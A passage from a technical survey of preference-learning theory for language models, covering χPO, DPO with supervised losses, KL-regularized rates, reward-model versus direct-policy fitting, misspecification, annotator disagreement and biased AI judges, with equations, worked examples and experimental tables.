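| Comparisons | KL penalty, best possible $\beta$ | KL plus chi-squared, $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00006 |

The problem changes with $n$, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' counterexample to greedy maximization. For any fixed version of the problem, more data would eventually identify $r_1$.

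### A one-line change to DPO

A developer could fit a reward and then optimize it under a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues prefer to fit the policy directly, as DPO does, but a pure chi-squared penalty doesn't allow this. It can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and at zero the optimal policy no longer reveals the response's reward. Adding a KL term prevents zeros, so they start from the objective

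$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Setting its derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+c(x),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The term $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty and $\log z$ from the KL penalty. As in the derivation of DPO, $c(x)$ cancels from every reward gap. Write $\rho_i^+$ and $\rho_i^-$ for the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the preferred and rejected responses. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) minimizes

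$$-\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(\rho_i^+)-\beta\phi(\rho_i^-)\big]\Big),$$

where the clip limits the gap to between $-2R$ and $2R$ for rewards between 0 and $R$. Replacing $\phi$ with the logarithm and removing the clip gives back DPO.

The new term tightens the limit on how far a policy can move from the reference policy. Under the mixed penalty, no response can become more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, which is 11 times for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Under a KL penalty, the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$, or about 22,000 times for the same values.

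### How pessimism survives the change of variables

The χPO loss is a likelihood with no explicit penalty, but its minimizer is still pessimistic because fitting the policy is equivalent to fitting its implied reward and optimizing that reward under the penalty. This equivalence holds because, by the central lemma of Huang and colleagues, any policy $\hat\pi$ with positive probabilities exactly maximizes the mixed objective under its implied reward, $\hat r=\beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The lemma follows from the concavity of the objective and the fact that $\hat\pi$ satisfies its first-order condition.

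The same lemma applies to DPO and the KL penalty, so the advantage of χPO has to come from the divergence itself. The implied reward can overestimate the learned policy by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$, while the penalty subtracts $\beta\chi^2$. Whatever the value of $\chi^2$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}-\beta\,\chi^2\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$, the right side is 0.25. In the two-response example, the reward of the policy that always writes the rare response can be overestimated by as much as 2.2. The chi-squared penalty for this policy is 5, which exceeds this overestimate, but the KL penalty is only 0.07.

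The penalty also falls on good policies, lowering the value of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by an amount of order $\beta\,\mathcal C^{\pi^*}$. So $\beta$ has to be large enough to control the overestimation without making the learner too conservative.

### The guarantee and its factors

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues rests on four assumptions.

- Both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy, and the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and $R$, where $R\ge1$.
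- The policy class $\Pi$ is finite and contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. (Huang and colleagues note that standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes.)
- No policy in $\Pi$ implies a reward gap larger than $V$ between any two responses, where $V\ge R$.
- Training finds the exact minimizer of the loss.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparison policy $\pi^*$ satisfies, up to a constant,

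$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,\mathcal C^{\pi^*}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

With the best $\beta$ for a given $\pi^*$, only the first term matters, so single-policy concentrability is enough. But choosing that $\beta$ requires knowing $\mathcal C^{\pi^*}$. Otherwise, the bound has $\mathcal C^{\pi^*}$ in place of $\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}}$, so a coefficient of 100 means 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

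The reward range is a bigger obstacle. The number of comparisons needed grows with $V^2e^{4R}$, which is about 220 for $R=1$ and $V=2$ but about 49 billion for $R=5$ and $V=10$. Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, but the model doesn't explain the size of the exponent, since the corresponding factor in FREEHAND's bound is about $e^{2R}$. The exponent is larger here because the clip allows fitted gaps of up to $2R$ when the true gaps are at most $R$.

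The assumption about $V$ caps every policy's density ratio at about $V/\beta$. Putting that cap into an all-policy coverage bound would give an error of order $n^{-1/3}$ at best, so the theorem's $n^{-1/2}$ rate is a real improvement. A variant that first fits an explicit reward and then optimizes it under a smoothed chi-squared penalty replaces $V$ with $R$. Its bound also includes the error from using a finite set of unlabelled prompts and any error in optimizing the policy.

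FREEHAND's coefficient can be smaller when rare responses share features with common ones, but $\mathcal C^\pi$ can't. Huang and colleagues say their techniques don't seem able to give tighter coefficients like FREEHAND's.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with 92,900 training comparisons. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries for 512 prompts against those in the supervised training data. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three random seeds.

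| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the two methods perform about equally. χPO does better with long training and a weak penalty, conditions under which DPO collapses. χPO still lost 8 points between two and four passes at $\beta=0.05$, so it didn't eliminate over-optimization. Comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ also somewhat overstates χPO's advantage, because its penalty is stronger at any given $\beta$.

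The code also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. To stabilize training, the researchers raised the ratio in $\phi$ to a power and reweighted the logarithm. They chose the power and the weight for χPO by a small grid search; DPO had neither setting. The listed values imply that only the second row used the ratio itself and that the others used its fourth root. The fourth root corresponds to a penalty between KL and chi-squared, with a slower guaranteed rate.

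### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Several groups proposed a different remedy in 2024, which adds an ordinary supervised loss to DPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a game between a policy and a reward:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

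Here $\mathcal L$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy. The inner minimum selects a reward that scores $\pi$ low but still fits the data reasonably well. This is FREEHAND's pessimism with a penalty instead of a hard limit on the likelihood.

Their Theorem 5.3 assumes that the true reward lies in a class of rewards between 0 and $R$ with a finite covering number. With $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and $\eta$ also proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the loss against any target policy $\pi$ is at most

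$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt n},$$

where $C$ is FREEHAND's coverage coefficient for $\pi$ relative to the baseline, and $\iota$ is the square root of the logarithm of the covering number divided by $\delta$. Only the target's coverage matters, and $C$ can benefit from shared features. The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 22,000 at $R=5$, so the dependence on the reward range is as steep as in χPO's theorem.

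Searching for the worst reward for every policy is impractical, so Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum. The best policy for a given reward then has its usual closed form, and the problem reduces to

$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The second term raises the probability of the baseline's responses, which in the experiments are the preferred responses in the dataset. In a simple case where A is preferred to B in the only comparison and a third response C is never compared, the term also keeps probability off C, and the new objective puts all the probability on A.

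XPO, the method for online exploration, uses the same kind of term with the opposite sign. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) combines both versions in one method, where changing the sign switches between pessimism for fixed data and optimism for online learning.

The swap is valid only if the reward class is "convex-like", meaning roughly that it contains a suitable compromise between any two of its members. Linear rewards satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because representing the average of two networks' outputs usually takes a larger network.

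The four-response example shows why this matters. In the original game, a policy that favours $a_2$ does badly because the minimum over rewards falls on $r_1$, under which $a_2$ is worthless. The response $a_0$ is safe under both rewards. After the swap, the learner must choose one reward before choosing the policy. When the data contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$, the supervised term is the same for $r_1$ and $r_2$, so it can't break the tie, and the learner may rely entirely on $r_2$. If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ would all score 1/2 under it, and the policy would leave $a_1$ and $a_2$ as rare relative to $a_0$ as before.

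Huang and colleagues prove on this basis that DPO plus a supervised loss has no single-policy guarantee for general classes, and they make the same criticism of a related proposal by Fisch and colleagues. The class used in the proof has only two rewards, whereas a large network may be able to approximate the average of two others. So the result shows that the published guarantee doesn't carry over to language models, but it doesn't show that the method fails on them.

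### When the KL penalty is part of the goal

All these results measure the loss in true reward. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the shortfall in the penalized objective, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This shortfall can shrink as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

Their key lemma implies that, for a policy that maximizes the fitted reward minus the penalty, the shortfall is at most

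$$\frac1\beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\tilde\pi}\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is a policy between the optimal and the learned one. Reward errors enter squared, as in the logarithmic regret bound of Wu and colleagues, and squared errors shrink as $1/n$.

A matching lower bound shows where the fast rate stops. For $\beta<1/4$ and a small enough shortfall $\varepsilon$, some problems need on the order of

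$$\min\left(\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

comparisons, where $N$ is the covering number of the reward class. The first term is smaller only when $\varepsilon<\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is a tenth of the second, but with a much weaker penalty the advantage disappears unless the developer demands a correspondingly tiny shortfall.

Zhao and colleagues reach the fast rate with two rounds of labelling.

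1. Collect $m$ comparisons of responses from the reference policy, fit a reward, and compute the best policy for it under the KL penalty.
2. Collect $n$ comparisons of responses from this intermediate policy.
3. Refit the reward to all the comparisons and optimize again.

For rewards between 0 and $B$, the required sizes are of order

$$m\sim\frac{D^2e^B\log N}{\beta^2},\qquad n\sim\frac{e^B\log N}{\beta\varepsilon}.$$

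The coefficient $D^2$ compares the largest squared reward error on any response with the average squared error under the reference policy. The first round makes the fitted reward accurate to within $\beta$ everywhere, so the intermediate policy covers the final one to within a constant factor. Poor coverage by the reference policy therefore increases only the amount of data needed in the first round, and that amount doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

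This doesn't contradict the result of Huang and colleagues, for two reasons. The first is the target. Suppose a response is 0.3 better than the rest and makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses. At $\beta=0.1$, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective writes it only 17% of the time, which loses 0.25 in true reward however many comparisons the developer collects. Zhao and colleagues count this policy as perfect. (At the same $\beta$, the mixed penalty is more timid still, at 3%, but χPO can afford to let $\beta$ shrink as the data grow.)

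The second reason is that the coverage condition requires $D^2$ to be moderate for every response, which is much closer to all-policy than to single-policy concentrability. In the four-response example, $D^2$ is about $n$, so the first round alone would need more comparisons than the dataset contains, and the theorem of Zhao and colleagues gives no guarantee.

The relevant result depends on why the developer uses the penalty. If the reference policy has qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as fluency, staying close to that policy is part of the goal, and the fast rate applies given good coverage. If the penalty only guards against errors in the reward, the relevant results are those of Huang and colleagues.

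### Private and corrupted labels

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends χPO to datasets with privacy protection or false labels. It replaces the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label. This limits the damage from any one false label, because the squared loss never exceeds 1, while the log loss is about 10 when the model gives the labeled choice a probability of 0.005%.

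To protect annotators' privacy, a system can flip each label at random before storing it. At a privacy parameter of 1, it flips a label with probability 27%. The method then multiplies the stored labels, coded as 1 and −1, by a known factor, 2.16 in this case, so that they match the original labels on average. Zhou and colleagues report an optimal rate for such data under single-policy concentrability and general policy classes. They also report what they describe as the first meaningful guarantee for general policy classes when a share of the labels comes from an arbitrary distribution instead.

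False labels can shift the estimated preference probabilities more if they enter after the random flipping, because the correction factor then magnifies them. If false labels make up 10% of the data, the shift can reach 10 percentage points when they enter before the flipping and about 16 points when they enter after it.

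## Is it better to fit a reward model first or to fit the policy directly?

Fitting a reward model first should take fewer comparisons when the reward is simpler than the policy that maximizes it. It also works better when the policy class is too small to contain the best policy. Fitting the policy directly, as DPO does, works better when the reward model is more limited than the policy class. If both methods can express the same rewards and training is exact, they return the same policy.

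### When the two methods agree

Suppose the rewards that the reward model can represent are exactly those implied by the policies available to DPO, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. If the likelihood has a unique maximizer up to such shifts, RLHF and DPO fit the same reward. Every policy is the KL-penalized optimum for its own implied reward, so the second stage of RLHF returns the DPO policy.

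*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence for any number of comparisons and any coverage, even when the true reward isn't in the class. The result makes the practical success of two-stage training puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements.

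### When one of the classes is too small

A class is misspecified when realizability fails. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method performs better under each kind of misspecification. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, and measure performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

If the reward class is adequate but the policy class is too small, two-stage RLHF learns the true reward and returns the best available policy. DPO can do worse. Suppose responses A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. In the policy class, the features of C are the average of those of A and B, so every policy produces A, B and C in proportions $e^u$, $e^{-u}$ and 1. With $\beta=0.1$, two-stage RLHF picks a large $u$ and nearly always produces A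 (nearly always producing B is equally good). DPO instead fits implied rewards to the preferences. People prefer A and B to C equally strongly, and these preferences push $u$ in opposite directions, so DPO settles on $u=0$. This is the reference policy, whose average reward is 0.67 instead of almost 1. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail in the same way, even with a sampling scheme designed to improve it.

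The result reverses if the reward model has these restricted features and the policy class is unrestricted. The fitted reward is then the same for all three responses, so two-stage RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO finds the optimum. If both classes have the same restriction, the two methods perform equally well, although online DPO can outperform both. If the restrictions differ, either method can perform better.

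Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO converges to when its class is too small. With unlimited labels, it minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,P_\pi(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times annotators compare $y$ with $y'$, $P^*$ is the true preference probability and $P_\pi$ is the one that the policy implies. If no policy matches every preference, the answer depends on which pairs are common.

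Their example uses the same one-parameter policy class and uniform reference policy, but with rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. These are the results for $\beta=1$:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
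| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that people prefer A to C. But in this class, making A more likely relative to C also makes B less likely, so B, the best response, loses most of its probability. The reference policy covers all three responses equally well, so the cause is neither poor coverage nor too little data. Gopalan and colleagues assume a large $\beta$ in their general analysis, but the reversal in this example happens at any $\beta$.

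To fix this, AuxDPO gives each response an extra adjustable reward $\delta$. For large $\beta$, the two-stage solution depends on the reward only through the average of $r\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference policy's responses, where the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights. Adding any $\delta$ for which the average of $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is zero therefore leaves that solution unchanged. In the example, this condition requires $\delta$ to be the same for A and B. AuxDPO can then match all the preferences exactly, and it finds the policy in the fourth row regardless of which pairs are common.

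With real data, AuxDPO fits a separate $\delta$ for every response and penalizes violations of the condition. A language model usually has far more weights than the dataset has responses, so $\delta=0$ may be the only exact solution, in which case the result depends on the strength of the penalty. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. The experiments show an improvement on DPO but don't compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF, the method it is meant to imitate.

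### Counting parameters

Even when both classes are adequate, the methods may need different amounts of data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare a linear reward with $d_R$ features and a log-linear policy, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto e^{\langle\theta,\psi(x,y)\rangle}$, with $d_P$ features. Ignoring coverage factors and logarithms, their bounds on the loss in true reward are of order

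$$\text{two-stage: }\ \beta K+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \beta K+\frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. The term $\beta K$ is the cost of the penalty. Two-stage RLHF can make it negligible by choosing a tiny $\beta$, but DPO can't, because its other term would grow. The best choice for DPO is $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a loss of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ if $K$ is moderate. With 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features, DPO then needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same bound.

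For a fixed $\beta$ and the same features, two-stage RLHF and DPO return the same policy unless the limits on parameter size interfere, so both methods' upper bounds apply to it. Nika and colleagues suggest that, for a fixed $\beta$ and equal dimensions, RLHF does better with few comparisons and DPO with many, because RLHF's bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and DPO's as $1/n$. This can't hold when the features are also the same. The faster rate comes from the KL-penalized objective, and Zhao and colleagues also obtained it for a two-stage method. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in sample complexity in this setting.

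Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the true reward differs from the best linear reward by up to $\epsilon$. The bound for two-stage RLHF then includes an extra loss of up to $2\epsilon$ that more data can't remove. The corresponding term for DPO is at most of order $\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it vanishes if $\beta$ shrinks as the data grow and that divergence stays bounded. But Nika and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the optimal penalized policy, whose implied reward is the true reward. DPO does better here because its policy class is richer than the reward class, as in the analysis by Shi and colleagues.

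### One reward parameter and 1,999 policy parameters

Suppose a model solves a problem by choosing one of 1,000 approaches and then carrying it out correctly or incorrectly. People care only about correctness, which adds 1 to the reward. A reward model that can recognize a correct answer has one parameter to learn, the value $w$ of being correct.

The optimal policy is much more complicated. If the reference policy succeeds with approach $i$ with probability $p_i$, the optimal policy chooses that approach with probability proportional to

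$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\big(1-p_i+p_i\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

At $\beta=0.5$, the factor in brackets is 6.8 for an approach that succeeds 90% of the time and 1.6 for one that succeeds 10% of the time. The policy therefore needs one probability for choosing each approach and another for succeeding with it, for a total of 1,999 free parameters.

With an unrestricted policy, DPO fits a separate reward to each of the 2,000 outcomes. Suppose half the answers are correct and annotators make 10,000 comparisons. The large-sample formula for logistic regression gives a standard error of about 0.03 for $w$ in the reward model. The typical error in DPO's implied reward gaps is about 0.9, almost as large as the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer. DPO would need roughly 1,800 times as many comparisons to match the reward model's average squared error.

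The second stage of RLHF still has to find out which approaches work. It samples answers from the policy and scores them with the reward model, which takes computing time but no annotators. This sampling adds no information about people's preferences, but it can be useful because it shows what the policy can do.

This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem. If DPO searched only the policies that are optimal for some value of $w$, it would also have just one parameter to learn. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that two-stage RLHF is maximum likelihood restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction other than fitting a simple reward first.

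The same problem arises at every token of a language model's response. Up to a constant, the optimal policy adds to the reference policy's log-probability for each token the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's continuations from that token. The policy therefore has to encode how each partial response is likely to turn out, whereas a reward model scores only the finished response.

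### How much a sparse reward helps

Shi and colleagues prove a separation between the two approaches for responses of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, but the optimal policy's choice of first token also depends on the rewards available from the second, which can involve all $d$. A reward estimator that exploits this sparsity has an average squared gap error of order $k\log d/n$. In their construction, any estimator of the DPO policy has an error of at least order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds about $d^2$.

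With 4,096 features, of which 10 matter, the ratio of these two rates is about 50. The advantage is much smaller at realistic levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which effective reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of the available features, which corresponds to a ratio of only about 2.9 to 1.6, ignoring constants.

The $k\log d/n$ rate also requires an estimator with a hard limit on the number of features, which is generally difficult to compute. The proven bound for the computationally efficient alternative is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is larger than $d/n$ whenever $n$ is large enough for the lower bound on DPO to apply. So the theorem proves an advantage in reward error only for the estimator that is difficult to compute.

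### What the experiments support

Swamy and colleagues tested the two approaches on summarization with Pythia models. They trained the reward model and the DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons. In the two-stage approach, the policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers ran DPO on the best and worst. Both approaches used the same optimizer and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage approach's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of direct DPO.

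They then tested several explanations for this advantage:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training stays closer to the reference policy | Use the same form of penalty for both | The advantage remained |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly triple the second-stage data by adding prompts | Almost no further improvement |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Use only responses from the starting model | A second stage still improved the DPO policy |
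| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | Compare predictions on familiar kinds of responses | The reward model was already better there |

The third test is less clear than the table suggests. When the second stage started from the original checkpoint instead of the DPO policy, it only matched ordinary DPO. So part of the original advantage may have come from training on responses closer to the policy's own outputs, which the equivalence theorem does not account for.

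Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward is simpler to learn than a good policy. They found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when writing a summary is no harder than judging one. For two-word summaries, the second stage added only about 1 percentage point to the win rate. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. A reward model would have to memorize the human-written summaries to predict this score, and a model that had memorized them could write them out.

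The ROUGE-L result also has a less interesting explanation, which is that a reward model that can't predict the score well wouldn't help, however hard the writing is. Under the hypothesis, the gap should also vanish with unlimited data, but it stayed roughly constant as the training set grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that the full dataset is still far too small to determine the best policy. That is plausible, but if so, this experiment couldn't have refuted the hypothesis. Since the reward model and the policy had nearly the same architecture, the explanation also requires that training favours simple functions, which they infer from other work on deep learning.

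The 2026 conference version of the paper by Shi and colleagues includes small tests of their predictions. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on safety data and used another model's scores as the true reward. Two-stage RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model. Both results match the theory, although in the first test RLHF used the true reward directly instead of learning one from comparisons. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, fitted reward models did better than DPO's implied rewards when data were scarce.

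| Condition | Method favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both can express the same rewards, and training is exact | Neither | They return the same policy |
| Adequate reward class, policy class too small | Two-stage RLHF | It finds the best available policy |
| Reward class too small, adequate policy class | DPO | It avoids the error in the reward model |
| Both classes too small in the same way | Neither, though online DPO can beat both | Fresh comparisons can improve the implied reward |
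| Both classes too small in different ways | Either | It depends on which reward leads to the better policy |
| Few comparisons, and a reward much simpler than the optimal policy | Two-stage RLHF, if the reward model exploits the simplicity | It has fewer parameters to learn from people |
| Very short responses, or a reward as complex as the policy | Little difference in the experiments | Learning the reward first saves little |

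## Which assumptions of the theory fail for language models?

Nearly all of the theory's assumptions fail to some extent for language models. Some failures only slow learning, and more comparisons make up for them. Others change the reward or policy that a method converges to, so more comparisons make the developer more certain of a wrong answer. The table ranks the failures roughly by how much worse they could make the learned reward or policy, even with unlimited data.

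| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Do more comparisons help? |
|---|---|---|
| One reward explains everyone's choices | The fit can rank responses wrongly, with no limit on the loss | No |
| The judge has no systematic bias | The fit treats the bias as quality | No |
| Some reward matches the preferences | The best fit depends on which responses the judge compared | Only with a different goal and wider coverage |
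| The reward class contains the true reward | An error remains, and poor coverage magnifies it | No |
| Both responses come from the reference policy | Coverage gets worse, and penalties may protect against the wrong errors | Partly |
| People judge the total reward of what they see | Little for single replies, but longer tasks can go wrong | No |
| Choices follow the logistic curve | Reward gaps have the wrong size, but their order usually survives | No |
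| Features stay fixed | The fit needs more data | Yes |
| Training finds the exact optimum | Training error adds to statistical error | No, but better training does |

### Annotators who want different things

The proofs assume that every label is drawn from one Bradley–Terry model, so they treat all disagreement as random noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when some disagreement comes from hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

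Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that every response has its own score and that there are unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs. Under these assumptions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating another one. This is because the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each score is zero at the best fit, so each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number (apart from a small regularization term). Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score. If the pairs come from the reference policy instead, the fit ranks responses by their win rate against that policy, by the same argument.

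Borda count can differ sharply from average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are from high-income families who don't want to hear about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 in utility from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so its fitted reward is 1.39 lower than that of leaving it out. The labels would be the same if the gain were 3, in which case leaving the information out would be right, or 100, in which case leaving it out would lose 19.2 in average utility. Theorem 3.4 of the paper proves that no deterministic learning rule can always recover even the order of average utilities from comparisons like these.

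The fit can rank responses incorrectly even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Suppose 60% of annotators give responses A, B and C utilities of 3, 1 and 0, and the other 40% give them 0, 1 and 0.5. A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C every time, so B's average win rate is 70% while A's is 60%, and the fit puts B first. If C weren't in the data, the fit would put A first.

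Even if annotators differ, the fitted order matches average utility when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on that distribution (Theorem 3.2). The grant example violates this assumption because opinions vary far more about one response than about the other. The theorem also doesn't cover the sizes of the gaps between responses, which fine-tuning with a KL penalty depends on.

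The earlier guarantees remain true. If the pooled choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the theorems hold for the pooled reward, but that reward may not match people's average utility. Whether average utility is the better target is also debatable. Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

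Agreement rates between annotators can't show how much their preferences differ. If 80% of labels favour A, two annotators agree 68% of the time, whether each annotator chooses A 80% of the time or 80% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B. Asking the same person twice would help distinguish these cases, since people would agree with themselves about 68% of the time in the first and always in the second.

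Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case where they knew the hidden context, the HH-RLHF dataset, in which half of the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on the two combined, then used them to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce harmful content. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

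| Training labels | Prompts on which the harmful response scores higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary fit | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, lowest 1% of that distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last two rows fits a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests hidden context. Differences between responses explained 0.63 and 0.53 of the variation in scores for the separate halves and 0.41 for the combined data. Fitting a distribution didn't make the reward model safer on its own, but scoring responses by the low end of the distribution did, because responses that are both harmful and helpful have high scores under one set of labels and low scores under the other. The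 researchers tested only reward models and didn't fine-tune a policy on them.

Differences between annotators also mean that, for some features, $n$ should be the number of annotators rather than the number of comparisons. Suppose people's taste for long answers varies with a standard deviation of 1 in reward units. The average taste of 40 annotators then has a standard error of 0.16, however many comparisons each of them makes, so $n$ is 40 for this feature.

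### AI judges

Replacing annotators with a language model removes the differences between people but can add a bias that every label shares. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but with reward $r^*+b$, where $b$ is a bonus for something irrelevant, such as length. If the better of two responses leads by 0.5 in true reward but only the worse one gets a bonus, of 1, the judge picks the worse one 62% of the time. Maximum likelihood converges to $r^*+b$, and every theorem holds for that reward, so more labels from the same judge would not reveal the mistake. The policy that maximizes $r^*+b$ can lose true reward, by up to the largest difference in bonus between responses.

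Biases that don't depend on the response do less harm. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to read two responses and choose one. Such a model may favour whichever response comes first, so they shuffled the order. If coming first adds 1 to a response's reward, shuffling makes a true gap of 2 look like a gap of 1.67, but the better response is still chosen more often.

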